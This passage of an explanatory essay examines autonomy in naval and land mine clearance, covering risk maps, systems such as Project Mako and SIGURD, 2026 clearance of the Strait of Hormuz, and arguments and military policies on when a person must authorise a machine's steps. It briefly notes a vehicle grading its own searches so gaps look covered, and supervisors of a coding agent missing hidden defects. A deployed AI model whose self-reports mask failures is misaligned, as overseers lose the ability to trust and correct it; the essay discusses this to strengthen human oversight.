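The estimate depends partly on distance, since sonar sees some ranges better than others. It also uses measurements from the sonar itself, such as how well successive pulses match and what texture the image has, which is a clue to the type of seabed. The method is Bayesian and produces both an expected value and a measure of uncertainty for each cell. To show the two on one map, the researchers add them together, so that a cell looks worse if the estimate is shaky. For example, a cell with an expected miss rate of 10% and an uncertainty of 2 points would show as 12%. A cell with an expected rate of only 8% but an uncertainty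 of 10 points would show as 18%. (These figures are invented.)

A map from a 2018 exercise, ESPMINEX18, shows why estimating risk for each cell is more useful than giving one score for the whole area. Some cells were red because the vehicle never covered them. One strip had lower risk because MUSCLE had passed over it twice. Elsewhere, orange and red veins marked places where ripples in the sand cast acoustic shadows that could hide a mine. A commander with such a map can send a vehicle back to those places or, if there is no time, route ships around them.

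The map gives the chance that the search would miss a mine *if one were there*. A captain wants to know the chance that a mine *is* there, which also depends on how likely the enemy was to have laid one. Suppose that the probability of a mine in a cell before the search is *p*, that the search would miss a mine with probability *m*, and that it finds nothing. The probability that the cell still holds a mine is then:

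*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If a search misses 20% of mines, finding nothing in a cell lowers its chance of holding a mine from 1% to about 0.2%, or from 10% to about 2.2%. Two such cells would have the same colour on the risk map, although one is roughly eleven times as dangerous as the other.

Small risks also add up across a channel. If it has 500 cells like the first one and the vehicle finds nothing in any of them, the chance that at least one mine remains is about 64%, assuming the cells are independent. Better sonar reduces *m*, but *p* comes from intelligence about the minelayer and may be little more than a guess.

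The map is also limited to predicting what the recognition software would miss. If the software detects a mine and an operator then dismisses it as a rock, the map won't show the error. Its estimates depend on having reference data for the sonar and software in use. *Generational Shift*, a 2018 paper by Rigby, McWilliams and Johnson on the design of mine-clearance ships, does not assume that uncrewed vehicles will find every mine. It proposes extra protection against underwater shock for a ship that follows such vehicles down a cleared channel.

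### A vehicle that changes its route without asking

The same measurements can guide a vehicle while it is still searching. In a simulation using data from ESPMINEX18, Dugelay and colleagues gave a vehicle only the shape of the search area and the time available, with no information about the seabed. It planned tracks to fit the area and updated its risk estimates after each one. When it came to a field of sand ripples, it turned its tracks to follow the ridges, which let it collect images with fewer shadows.

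The vehicle turned without anyone's approval. In Miller's terms, it had Full authority over its tracks inside an area that people had chosen. This permission is sensible because a bad turn mostly wastes battery. Waiting for an answer from the surface would waste more, since the vehicle could have finished the track by the time a person had looked at the ripples.

The search can still fail because the vehicle chooses its tracks using its own estimate of image quality, and the crew later judges the search by a map built from the same kind of estimate. If the software rates a poor image as good, the vehicle will not go back, and the map will show that spot as properly searched. A navy can guard against this by hiding a few dummy mines in the area and seeing how many the vehicle finds.

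### Who fires the charge

Publicity for current systems uses the word "autonomous" broadly. Britain and France share a programme, Maritime Mine Counter Measures, which uses uncrewed boats, towed sonars and remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the UK Government's *First uncrewed mine countermeasures vessel delivered to UK Royal Navy*, the head of Thales in the UK calls it a "world-first autonomous mine hunting system". Chris Cunnell, who manages these products at Thales, was more specific in an interview reported by Ruitenberg (2024) in *France, UK embrace fully drone-based naval mine hunting with new tech*. The autonomous functions he named were the boats' navigation and the deployment and operation of their payloads.

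"Payloads" could include the vehicle that destroys the mine, but *Système de lutte anti-mines futur (SLAMF)*, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' information sheet on the French side of the programme, mostly resolves the ambiguity. It assigns detecting, classifying and locating mines to autonomous underwater vehicles and a towed sonar, and identifying and destroying them to a "remote-controlled robot". Scott's *MMCM neutraliser completes first live firing from ROV* reports that the disposal equipment has completed its first live firing from such a vehicle, at a lake in Sweden.

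People prepare, monitor, control and evaluate the mission from a portable operations centre on land or on a ship, according to DefenseMirror's *Thales Demos Remote Underwater Vehicle's Mine Neutralization in MMCM Program*. The Royal Navy's *All set for Adventure as second autonomous mine warfare ‘primary system’* (2026) reports that Britain received the second of its four boats in April 2026. France is still waiting for part of its system. Ruitenberg reported that the first of eight autonomous underwater search vehicles should arrive in the first half of 2028.

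The Royal Navy's Project Mako is newer and simpler. The navy announced on 8 December 2026 that it was ready to deploy this "first autonomous mine neutralisation system", which it had developed in six months for £5 million. Willett (2026), in *Project Mako mine killer offers rapid deployment option*, gives enough detail to follow a mission through:

1. A separate search vehicle, such as a REMUS, surveys the area for objects that look like mines.
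2. An uncrewed boat follows a pre-planned route to the site and launches a small submersible called Valor, while operators watch from a control centre.
3. Operators use hand-held controllers to manoeuvre the submersible, which has cameras, sonar and a tether 300 metres long.
4. A device called Viper, mounted under the submersible, nails a shaped charge to the mine. Each submersible can carry four.
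5. The submersible backs away, and the operators "effect the neutralisation" with the same hand-held controllers.

A human also makes a judgement between the first two steps. Lieutenant Commander Darren Cooper, who commands one of the navy's mine warfare squadrons, explained in Forces News' *From North Sea oil rigs to sea mines* (2026) that the search vehicle comes back so that its data can be analysed. The navy sends the submersible if it suspects a mine. BlackSeaNews' *Цивільні технології допомогли ВМС Британії за 6 місяців отримати автономний комплекс*, a Ukrainian summary of the navy's announcement, states that in the last step the operator detonates the charge from a safe distance, once the submersible has confirmed what the object is.

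The boat is therefore the most autonomous part of Mako. Willett describes its performance as "degree three" autonomy, probably referring to the International Maritime Organization's scale for ships. On that scale, a degree three ship is remotely controlled with nobody on board, and only a degree four ship is fully autonomous.

Mako's operators both authorise the explosion and carry it out, which is closer to Recommend than to Approval on Miller's scale. A navy could instead have the machine fire the charge after an officer approves, which would leave the officer with the same authority and less manual work.

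In November 2026, the American shipbuilder HII and Thales announced that they had demonstrated an "end-to-end autonomous" capability. Seapower Magazine's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026) divides the mission into "find, fix, finish". HII's REMUS 620 vehicle searches autonomously. Operators then classify and locate the mine-like objects with help from Thales's software, which analyses the contacts and uses automatic target recognition. Finally, a remotely operated vehicle called ANGLER finds each object again, identifies it visually and provides "the means to engage and neutralize" the mine.

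That last phrase could describe either a vehicle that fires by itself or one that waits for an operator. ANGLER is remotely operated, which suggests that it waits for an operator. "End-to-end" seems to mean that the equipment covers every step, not necessarily that it makes the decision at every step.

The broadest claim of autonomy concerns SIGURD, a system that Vatn Systems launched in July 2026. *Vatn Systems unveils SIGURD modular mine countermeasure system* (Singsit, 2026) describes it as designed to "autonomously detect and neutralise naval mines", which plainly includes neutralisation. However, a machine that can place and fire a charge without anyone steering it may still need permission to start, and buyers would have to ask the company whether SIGURD does.

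*L'autonomisation dans le milieu sous-marin* (Furgolle, 2026), a broader survey from the French research institute Ifri, supports reading such claims narrowly. It finds that the "autonomy" of underwater drones has in practice mostly meant remote operation or supervision, and that the technology for fully autonomous operations is still at a very early stage. Thales itself presents today's mix of people and machines as a bridge to "a fully autonomous future".

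### The trials without an operator in the loop

Shephard Media's *UDT 2016* (2016) reported from an undersea defence conference that the American and British militaries had tested fully autonomous systems for disposing of mines. Much of the programme was classified, but Shephard thought one of the systems might have been Archerfish, a mine disposal vehicle.

An official at the conference said that working without an operator in the loop would require a change in naval doctrine. A human operator would continue to make the final decision until all sides were happy for the machine to do so.

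The trials show that engineers had a machine to test ten years ago, but the secrecy makes it impossible to judge how well it worked. The official's comments are more informative, because the official named doctrine and acceptance as the obstacles, rather than the machine's ability to destroy a mine. The official also set no measurable condition for handing over the decision. "Happy" could mean a certain error rate, a legal opinion or just a change in attitude.

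Two years later, British engineers were still designing for a human to make the decision. Rigby and colleagues considered keeping the mother ship over the horizon while robots cleared a minefield 50 nautical miles deep. One of their objections was that the communications would have to support "man-in-the-loop positive control over disposal activity at range", carry large amounts of sonar data and avoid enemy interference.

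Distance was a problem even without the communications. Most of the underwater search vehicles in use at the time had a top speed of 6 knots and lasted about ten hours. Crossing the minefield once would take more than eight hours, which leaves no energy for the return trip. An uncrewed boat could carry the vehicles part of the way, but the officer's approval would still need a link to wherever they ended up. (What a vehicle should do if that link fails is a separate design decision.)

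### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has given navies an urgent use for these machines. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to international shipping and laid mines there. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 27 August 2026 that American forces had cleared the mines from the internationally recognised shipping lanes. The work had taken about four and a half months.

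The largest mine-clearance job of the year, in the Strait of Hormuz, still relied partly on divers despite progress in uncrewed systems. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a secret operation with both divers and drones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* attributes a mission of about the same length, four months, to the navy's special forces.

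By early December, Britain had prepared equipment but had not committed it to clearing the strait. In March, the Royal Navy announced that it was turning the support ship RFA Lyme Bay into a base for mine-clearance vehicles with "varying levels of autonomy" (Barton, 2026, *UK Royal Navy equips RFA Lyme Bay for unmanned MCM*). The ship left Gibraltar around the start of June for a possible multinational mission. Its cargo included two sets of Defender-Viper, a portable submersible that Ukrainian forces had already used. Project Mako became available for the same purpose in December.

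The Royal Navy (2026) describes how operators destroy a mine with Defender-Viper. The submersible can travel to preset coordinates by itself or under manual control, and sends back video and sonar throughout. It nails the charge to the mine, then withdraws, letting out a firing cable behind it. The operator then announces the firing and detonates the charge. The cable avoids the difficulty of sending a command through water by sound, and means the charge goes off when a particular person fires it.

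The harder decision in Hormuz was when to call the water safe. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) describes three incompatible positions: Cooper claimed that the routes were clear, President Trump claimed that the whole strait was, and Tehran claimed that only Iran knew where the mines were. Cooper's claim was the most limited and the easiest to support, because a navy can search a lane several times without searching the rest of the strait. Iran's claim was self-serving, but without the minelayer's records, nobody can be sure of the *p* in the calculation above.

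A clearance statement can also go out of date. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 29 November American forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that was trying to lay more mines in the strait. The next day, *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) described efforts to clear the strait as still "hotly contested". Even a perfect search in August would not find a mine laid in November, so whoever declares a lane open also has to keep watching it.

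### Mines on land

Clearing land for civilians is slower than military clearance, and its goal is stricter because a farmer will plough the whole field, perhaps for decades. An army crossing a minefield under fire may accept some losses, and a navy can send ships around a doubtful patch of seabed.

The International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, set the usual rules for mine clearance. They treat land as cleared once the demining organisation has removed or destroyed all explosive hazards in a specified area to a specified depth. Clearance applies only within those limits, so land cleared to 20 centimetres may still be unsafe for digging a well.

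For disposal, the critical step, the standards base permission on a person's qualifications and what they have found. A person with a basic qualification may destroy single items of familiar types where they lie. Moving explosives, or making an unfamiliar device safe by hand, requires a higher qualification. The standards assume that a qualified person is in charge, so a machine fits easily into this scheme if it works under that person's direction, but not if it chooses for itself what to destroy.

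Flailing is the land equivalent of minesweeping. An armoured machine beats the soil with chains attached to a rotating drum, setting off or breaking up the mines it hits. Its operator doesn't examine each mine first. People or dogs commonly check the ground afterwards, because a flail can leave live explosives behind.

Most recent AI projects focus on detection. In Ukraine, the demining charity HALO Trust has used software to look for mines and other traces of fighting in drone photographs, which would otherwise take analysts many hours. The results show deminers where to look, but deminers still have to go to the field, confirm what is there and deal with it. Ukraine's government has also worked with the software company Palantir on deciding which land to clear first. This is a decision about allocating tasks, like those in the upper layer of the NATO design.

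In such projects, a false alarm only takes up a deminer's time. The greater danger is that an overstretched agency could start releasing land without sending anyone to look, because the software found nothing in the photographs. A drone's camera can't see a mine under soil or thick grass, so such photographs are weak evidence that a field is safe.

The standards allow an organisation to release land without clearing all of it. Surveyors can cancel a suspected minefield's listing if they find no evidence of explosives, or reduce the suspected area after a closer technical survey. They must first have made "all reasonable effort", which means that further work would be out of proportion to what they could expect to find. National authorities set the detailed criteria. Software can contribute evidence to that judgement, but how much effort is reasonable depends on how the land will be used and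 how much risk the people living there should bear.

Declaring ground clear is therefore also a critical step. Like an order to detonate, it can kill someone if it is wrong. The detonation happens at once, in front of the person who ordered it, but a mistaken certificate may go unnoticed until somebody steps on a mine years later. A designer who looks only for visibly dangerous steps could easily reserve the decision to detonate for a person and let the software fill in the certificate.

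## Why should a person have to authorise a particular step?

Making a vehicle wait for an officer's authorisation before it fires a charge takes time, battery power and the officer's attention. People who defend the requirement give five main reasons: nobody can undo the step, a mistake would do serious harm, the officer has information that the vehicle lacks, someone must be accountable for the result, and people ought to make some decisions themselves, whatever the machine's error rate.

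Irreversibility, harm and knowledge are reasons to require a person's authorisation because the machine might be wrong. They can still apply if the machine becomes more accurate than the officer, but would not if it never made mistakes. Even then, the need for someone to be answerable and the claim that some decisions belong to people would still be reasons to require authorisation.

### Irreversible steps and harmful steps

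Whether a step needs a person's authorisation should depend on the harm it could do, as well as on whether it can be reversed. Advice to designers often puts irreversibility first. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers building AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases "always warrant approval". This is too strict as a general rule. A detonation that destroys a rock on an empty seabed is as irreversible as one that kills a diver, but it wastes only a charge and some time. Some reversible steps are also dangerous. A nurse can turn off a drip that is delivering the wrong drug, but perhaps not before it has harmed the patient.

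Irreversibility matters because a mistake does its full damage when people can't undo the step. If they can undo it, the loss is roughly the time and resources needed to notice and repair the mistake, plus any harm in the meantime.

An officer who refuses to detonate a mine can reconsider in an hour, when the mine will still be there, but an officer who agrees can't undo the detonation. This is a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and therefore to have someone who can refuse. It doesn't apply when the results of waiting can't be undone either, for example when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

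Two published designs for software agents combine irreversibility and harm differently. The agent in *Magentic-UI* (2025) has instructions to request approval if an action is irreversible *or* potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. This is cautious, but a person has to approve permanent actions even when they are harmless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) rates both how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. Software then blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and leaves the rest to a person. The design limits the number of requests because users who see too many start to approve them by reflex.

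### What the officer knows

An officer may have information that does not come from the vehicle's sensors. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), an engineering paper from University College London, assumes that the human leader of such a team will probably have other sources, such as phones and direct visual checks. If a colleague rings to say that a diver has gone into the water early, the officer can prevent an accident that better sonar software might not prevent.

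This reason weakens if the navy can give the machine the same information, for instance by loading the divers' schedule. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a similar choice for software agents. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records for it or ask a person who is also supervising other agents. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that each search finds an existing answer half the time. The first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so asking soon becomes the better option.

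In the model, the person's answers are always correct. This assumption suits questions about the person's own wishes, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, better than questions such as "Is this a mine?"

A person and a machine may make different mistakes even when they look at the same object. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle, an error that few people would make. A person can therefore be a useful check even on a machine that is more accurate overall.

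### Working out whether to ask

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. It compares their expected results, using how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how common faults are, and what right and wrong decisions cost or gain. A similar calculation can show whether to add a person's approval to a machine's decision. It needs six quantities:

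- *p*: the chance that the machine is wrong to want to take the step
- *L*: the loss if a wrong act goes ahead
- *d*: the chance that the person catches a wrong act
- *f*: the chance that the person blocks a right act
- *V*: the loss from blocking a right act
- *c*: the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay

Assume that a correct veto costs nothing. Without approval, the expected loss per step is *pL*. With approval, there are three sources of loss: wrong acts that the person misses, *p*(1 − *d*)*L*; right acts that the person blocks, (1 − *p*)*fV*; and the asking itself, *c*. Approval pays when these three add up to less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

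*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V* + *c*

The left side is the loss the person prevents, and the right side is the loss the person adds. The table uses invented numbers, starting from *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, *V* = 10 and *c* = 2.

| Case | Loss prevented | Loss added | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong act is very costly: *L* = 1000 | 16 | 2.49 | Yes |
| A wrong act is cheap: *L* = 5 | 0.08 | 2.49 | No |
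| *L* = 1000, but the person rarely catches errors: *d* = 0.1 | 2 | 2.49 | No |
| *L* = 1000, but the machine is rarely wrong: *p* = 0.002 | 1.6 | 2.5 | No |
| *L* = 1000, but blocking a right act is just as costly: *V* = 1000 | 16 | 51 | No |

With the starting numbers, asking is worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 156. The second row could describe an irreversible but trivial action, such as sending a routine email, where a rule of always asking would do more harm than good.

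The first row shows that a person's authorisation can still be worth requiring when the machine is more accurate than the person. Suppose the vehicle asks for permission 1,000 times and is wrong 20 times. The officer catches 16 of these errors but also blocks 49 of the 980 right acts. This raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 53, but the total loss falls from 20,000 to 6,490, because each mistake the officer prevents would have caused a hundred times the loss of each one the officer adds.

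That reason for asking holds until *p* is low enough for the stakes, which in this example means below about 0.3%. If *L* were a million, *p* would have to fall to about three in a million, which few test programmes could establish. The value of *p* also depends on where the machine operates. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may work almost perfectly in a laboratory, jam more often in a forest and more often still in a sandy desert. A navy that measured its vehicle's error rate over smooth sand would need to measure it again over a rocky seabed.

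In the third row, the officer sees only what the machine shows. Suppose the software chooses one sonar image, draws a box around the object and labels it "mine". The officer then has little evidence beyond what misled the software, so *d* falls, perhaps to 0.1. Requiring approval now does more harm than good, although the stakes are as high as before. An officer's confidence does not guarantee that *d* is high. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks.

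*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related rule for checking data that software has read from financial documents. Review is worthwhile if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the software read an entry correctly and *r* is the chance that the entry is still wrong after review. With the starting numbers, and if reviewers introduce no errors, *r* is 0.004 and *q* is 0.98. When *L* is 1000, the threshold is 0.994, so a person should review the entry. When *L* is 5, the threshold drops to about 0.6, so review is not worthwhile. The software's confidence is the same in both cases, so the paper rejects a single confidence threshold for every entry. The rule has no separate term for the loss from blocking a correct action. This omission is harmless for invoices but serious for mines.

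The burden of asking also varies. Wang and colleagues divide it into the interruption to the person, the time taken to answer, and the delay to the task. They found that when several agents share one person, no rule based on each agent alone gives the best result, because each question may hold up the others. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, reduced the burden by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

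### Someone to answer for it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) recounts his example of an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the designers, who built the aircraft to learn and adapt in ways they can't predict, or the commander, who didn't control its choice. He also thought punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings.

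Simpson and Müller deny the existence of the responsibility gap that having an officer approve each attack would seem to close. They compare the machine to a child soldier. Adults who arm a child and send the child into battle are responsible for the killings that follow, even if they couldn't have predicted each one. They argue that the same is true of senior officers and politicians who send out a machine that is nearly, but not fully, competent.

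They also explain how people can be responsible for a machine's failures without approving its individual actions. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, its *tolerance level*, which reflects the cost of building it, its value, and who would suffer if it failed. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and a once-in-300-years flood knocked it down, perhaps nobody is to blame. A navy could set a tolerance level for a mine-disposal vehicle, such as a maximum rate of wrong detonations, and name the official who accepted it.

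*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* makes it a design requirement that an inquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. The paper gives each part of the system an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring to its superior, and forbids it all others. It also proposes triggers that refer certain critical actions to the human leader before the system carries them out. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do.

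Someone must therefore still be answerable as the machine improves, but this is only a limited argument for approving each step, because a navy can meet that need by naming whoever set the vehicle's limits. With approval, a person has also looked at the particular object and decided to destroy it. If the explosion kills someone, the family may find an explanation from the person who approved it more satisfying than hearing that the death was within an accepted failure rate.

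### Decisions that ought to be human

Some people think that anyone a weapon targets is owed such an explanation. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objections based on the limits of the technology from those that would apply however well it worked, such as the loss of human agency and dignity. On this view, how a person dies matters as well as whether they die.

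The ICRC bases its reasoning on the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon specifies a type of target, an area and a period of time, without knowing exactly what the weapon will attack, or where and when. The weapon attacks an enemy soldier who matches the target description, whereas a human soldier could still choose to hold fire, even against a lawful target. People can explain what caused the weapon to attack, but perhaps nobody can justify attacking that soldier in those circumstances. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

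The obvious objection to requiring human decisions is that a more accurate machine would kill fewer people by mistake. If soldiers would mistakenly kill twenty civilians where a machine would kill ten, the requirement would lead to ten more deaths, and those ten people would have little reason to think it had respected their dignity. The ICRC replies that claims of reduced risk depend on the context and remain contentious without evidence. That is a fair reason to question whether machines would kill fewer civilians, but it leaves open how many additional deaths would be acceptable to keep the decision with a human if they did.

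This argument is much weaker in mine hunting. The ICRC finds the ethical concerns most acute when a weapon targets people directly, and a mine is an object. It also compares landmines to simple autonomous weapons, because the person who lays one doesn't know who will set it off, or when. The argument is somewhat stronger if people may be near the explosion, but a navy that wants a person to authorise every detonation will mostly have to rely on the other reasons.

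A designer who accepts the argument needs a separate rule that requires permission regardless of the expected loss. Making *L* very large isn't enough, because the left side of the inequality is still zero when *p* is zero, so the inequality would never favour asking a person about a perfect machine's decisions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches for software assistants. It weighs the harm from interrupting the user, asking questions and acting wrongly, but it doesn't let the assistant act in the outside world while it is unknown whether the assistant has authorisation. The assistant may still ask for authorisation.

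### The case against asking

Critics can accept that some decisions are grave and still think that requiring approval makes matters worse. It may keep people in danger to supervise the machine, and it slows work that may be urgent. As the fifth case in the table shows, a person who wrongly blocks an urgent act may do as much harm as a machine that wrongly takes one. Deciding can also harm the person who decides. An essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), argues that if such weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, using them would spare soldiers psychological harm and relieve young adults of much of the moral burden of their country's wars.

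The argument from physical danger is the easiest to answer because, as the ICRC points out, remote control already takes soldiers out of harm's way without letting the machine choose its own targets. The ICRC allows a possible exception for threats that arrive too fast for people to respond, such as incoming missiles. There may be another underwater, if the crew has to bring its ship closer to the mines to keep in contact with the vehicle. The psychological argument matters more for drone crews who kill people than for officers who approve the destruction of mines. It also depends on the machine being reliable, since a soldier who deploys one that kills the wrong people may carry a psychological burden too.

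The hardest objection is that the person who authorises a step may be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame for such a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

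One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had made a grave mistake, and newspaper headlines blamed human error, but the plant's designers had given the operators misleading information, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In terms of the formula, the operators blocked a right act, and *V* was enormous.

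A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while the software was driving. But attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish objects to giving people a job that research has shown they do badly, taking over from automation at the last moment, and then treating them as the part of the system that failed. She doesn't claim that such operators are blameless.

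An approval step can easily create the same trap. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a driver should "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. This is a safeguard if the driver checks the mirror first, because the driver may see a motorcycle that the car has missed, but a driver who clicks without looking adds no safety and may still get the blame for a crash. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a step, with only one picture to go on and a commander who expects a yes, would be in a worse position, because the driver can at least check the surroundings directly.

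But the operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had established the cause. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly soon after a highly publicised accident. Keeping a record of what the operator saw, and how long they had to respond, could therefore protect the operator.

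The better reply is to make the approval a real decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, holds that effective oversight must reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), reviewers need to be able to do the task unaided, and to have enough time and information. They should record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and supervisors should occasionally plant errors to see whether the reviewers catch them. The paper concludes that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing.

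These conditions raise *d*, so they make the approval more useful as well as fairer to the person giving it. They also take time and money, and sometimes a navy can't meet them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that when there is too little time for a competent review, the machine should act within limits that people have set beforehand. The people who set those limits should answer for what happens. If they aren't willing to, the navy shouldn't give the step to the machine, and adding an officer who can only approve wouldn't make the step safer.

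## What do law and military policy require?

No general law requires a person to approve what an autonomous machine does. Existing rules apply to particular functions, such as choosing a target or matching a face, so they may cover a vehicle when it fires but not while it searches. Military rules mostly call for human judgement about the use of force, but they rarely require anyone to approve each strike, and a commander can exercise that judgement hours before an explosion.

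### Critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross did much to establish this approach. In 2016 it defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, while attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

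A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for the crew may be one, even if it can't navigate. Ten years later, diplomats still use the idea. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria supported a draft definition of autonomous weapons because it captured their "critical function".

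SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the definition drafted in the UN talks would not cover AI systems that inform targeting decisions, though some people think these systems raise similar concerns. Automatic target recognition in mine hunting is an example when an officer makes the final choice.

### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026), a legal working paper from the University of Exeter, cites the edition of 25 January 2023, and anyone relying on that edition should check for later amendments. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

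- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank candidates, time the shot and steer towards the chosen target.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but lets the operator step in and stop it.

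The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons without a human in the loop, though people sometimes describe it that way. In its primer on US policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but don't have to control the weapon manually.

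Suppose a commander sends a weapon into an area for two hours, knowing that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if nobody approves each shot. Whether the level of judgement was appropriate depends on how well the commander knew the area and how reliably the weapon recognises tanks.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

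One design rule comes close to requiring human approval. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It therefore needs a person's permission to continue beyond those limits, but not to engage each target within them.

### The British policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system's operation beforehand, so an officer could satisfy the policy without seeing each target.

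JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the statement's ethical principles into instructions for the ministry's staff. The ministry published the first part in November 2024. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their AI, make clear who is responsible for it, test it and train its users. They must refer more serious risks to more senior people.

JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including software that isn't part of a weapon. In mine hunting, it therefore applies to the program that classifies sonar contacts, even if the vehicle carrying the sonar is unarmed. But it has no list of steps that only a person may decide, so the project team has to work out how to divide decisions between people and software, and justify that division.

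### The text from the UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

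*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the report's definition. The definition covers weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

An earlier draft of the definition listed only selecting and engaging targets, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. Adding that word narrows the definition. Read literally, the definition now excludes any weapon that depends on a person to identify the target, even if the machine does everything else.

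Before the group adopted the definition, its chair put two interpretations on record, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. The first is that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. A navy might therefore have an autonomous weapon even if its operators choose to approve every shot, because the software could fire without them. If the weapon can't fire until a person connects the firing circuit, the navy has a better case that it falls outside the definition.

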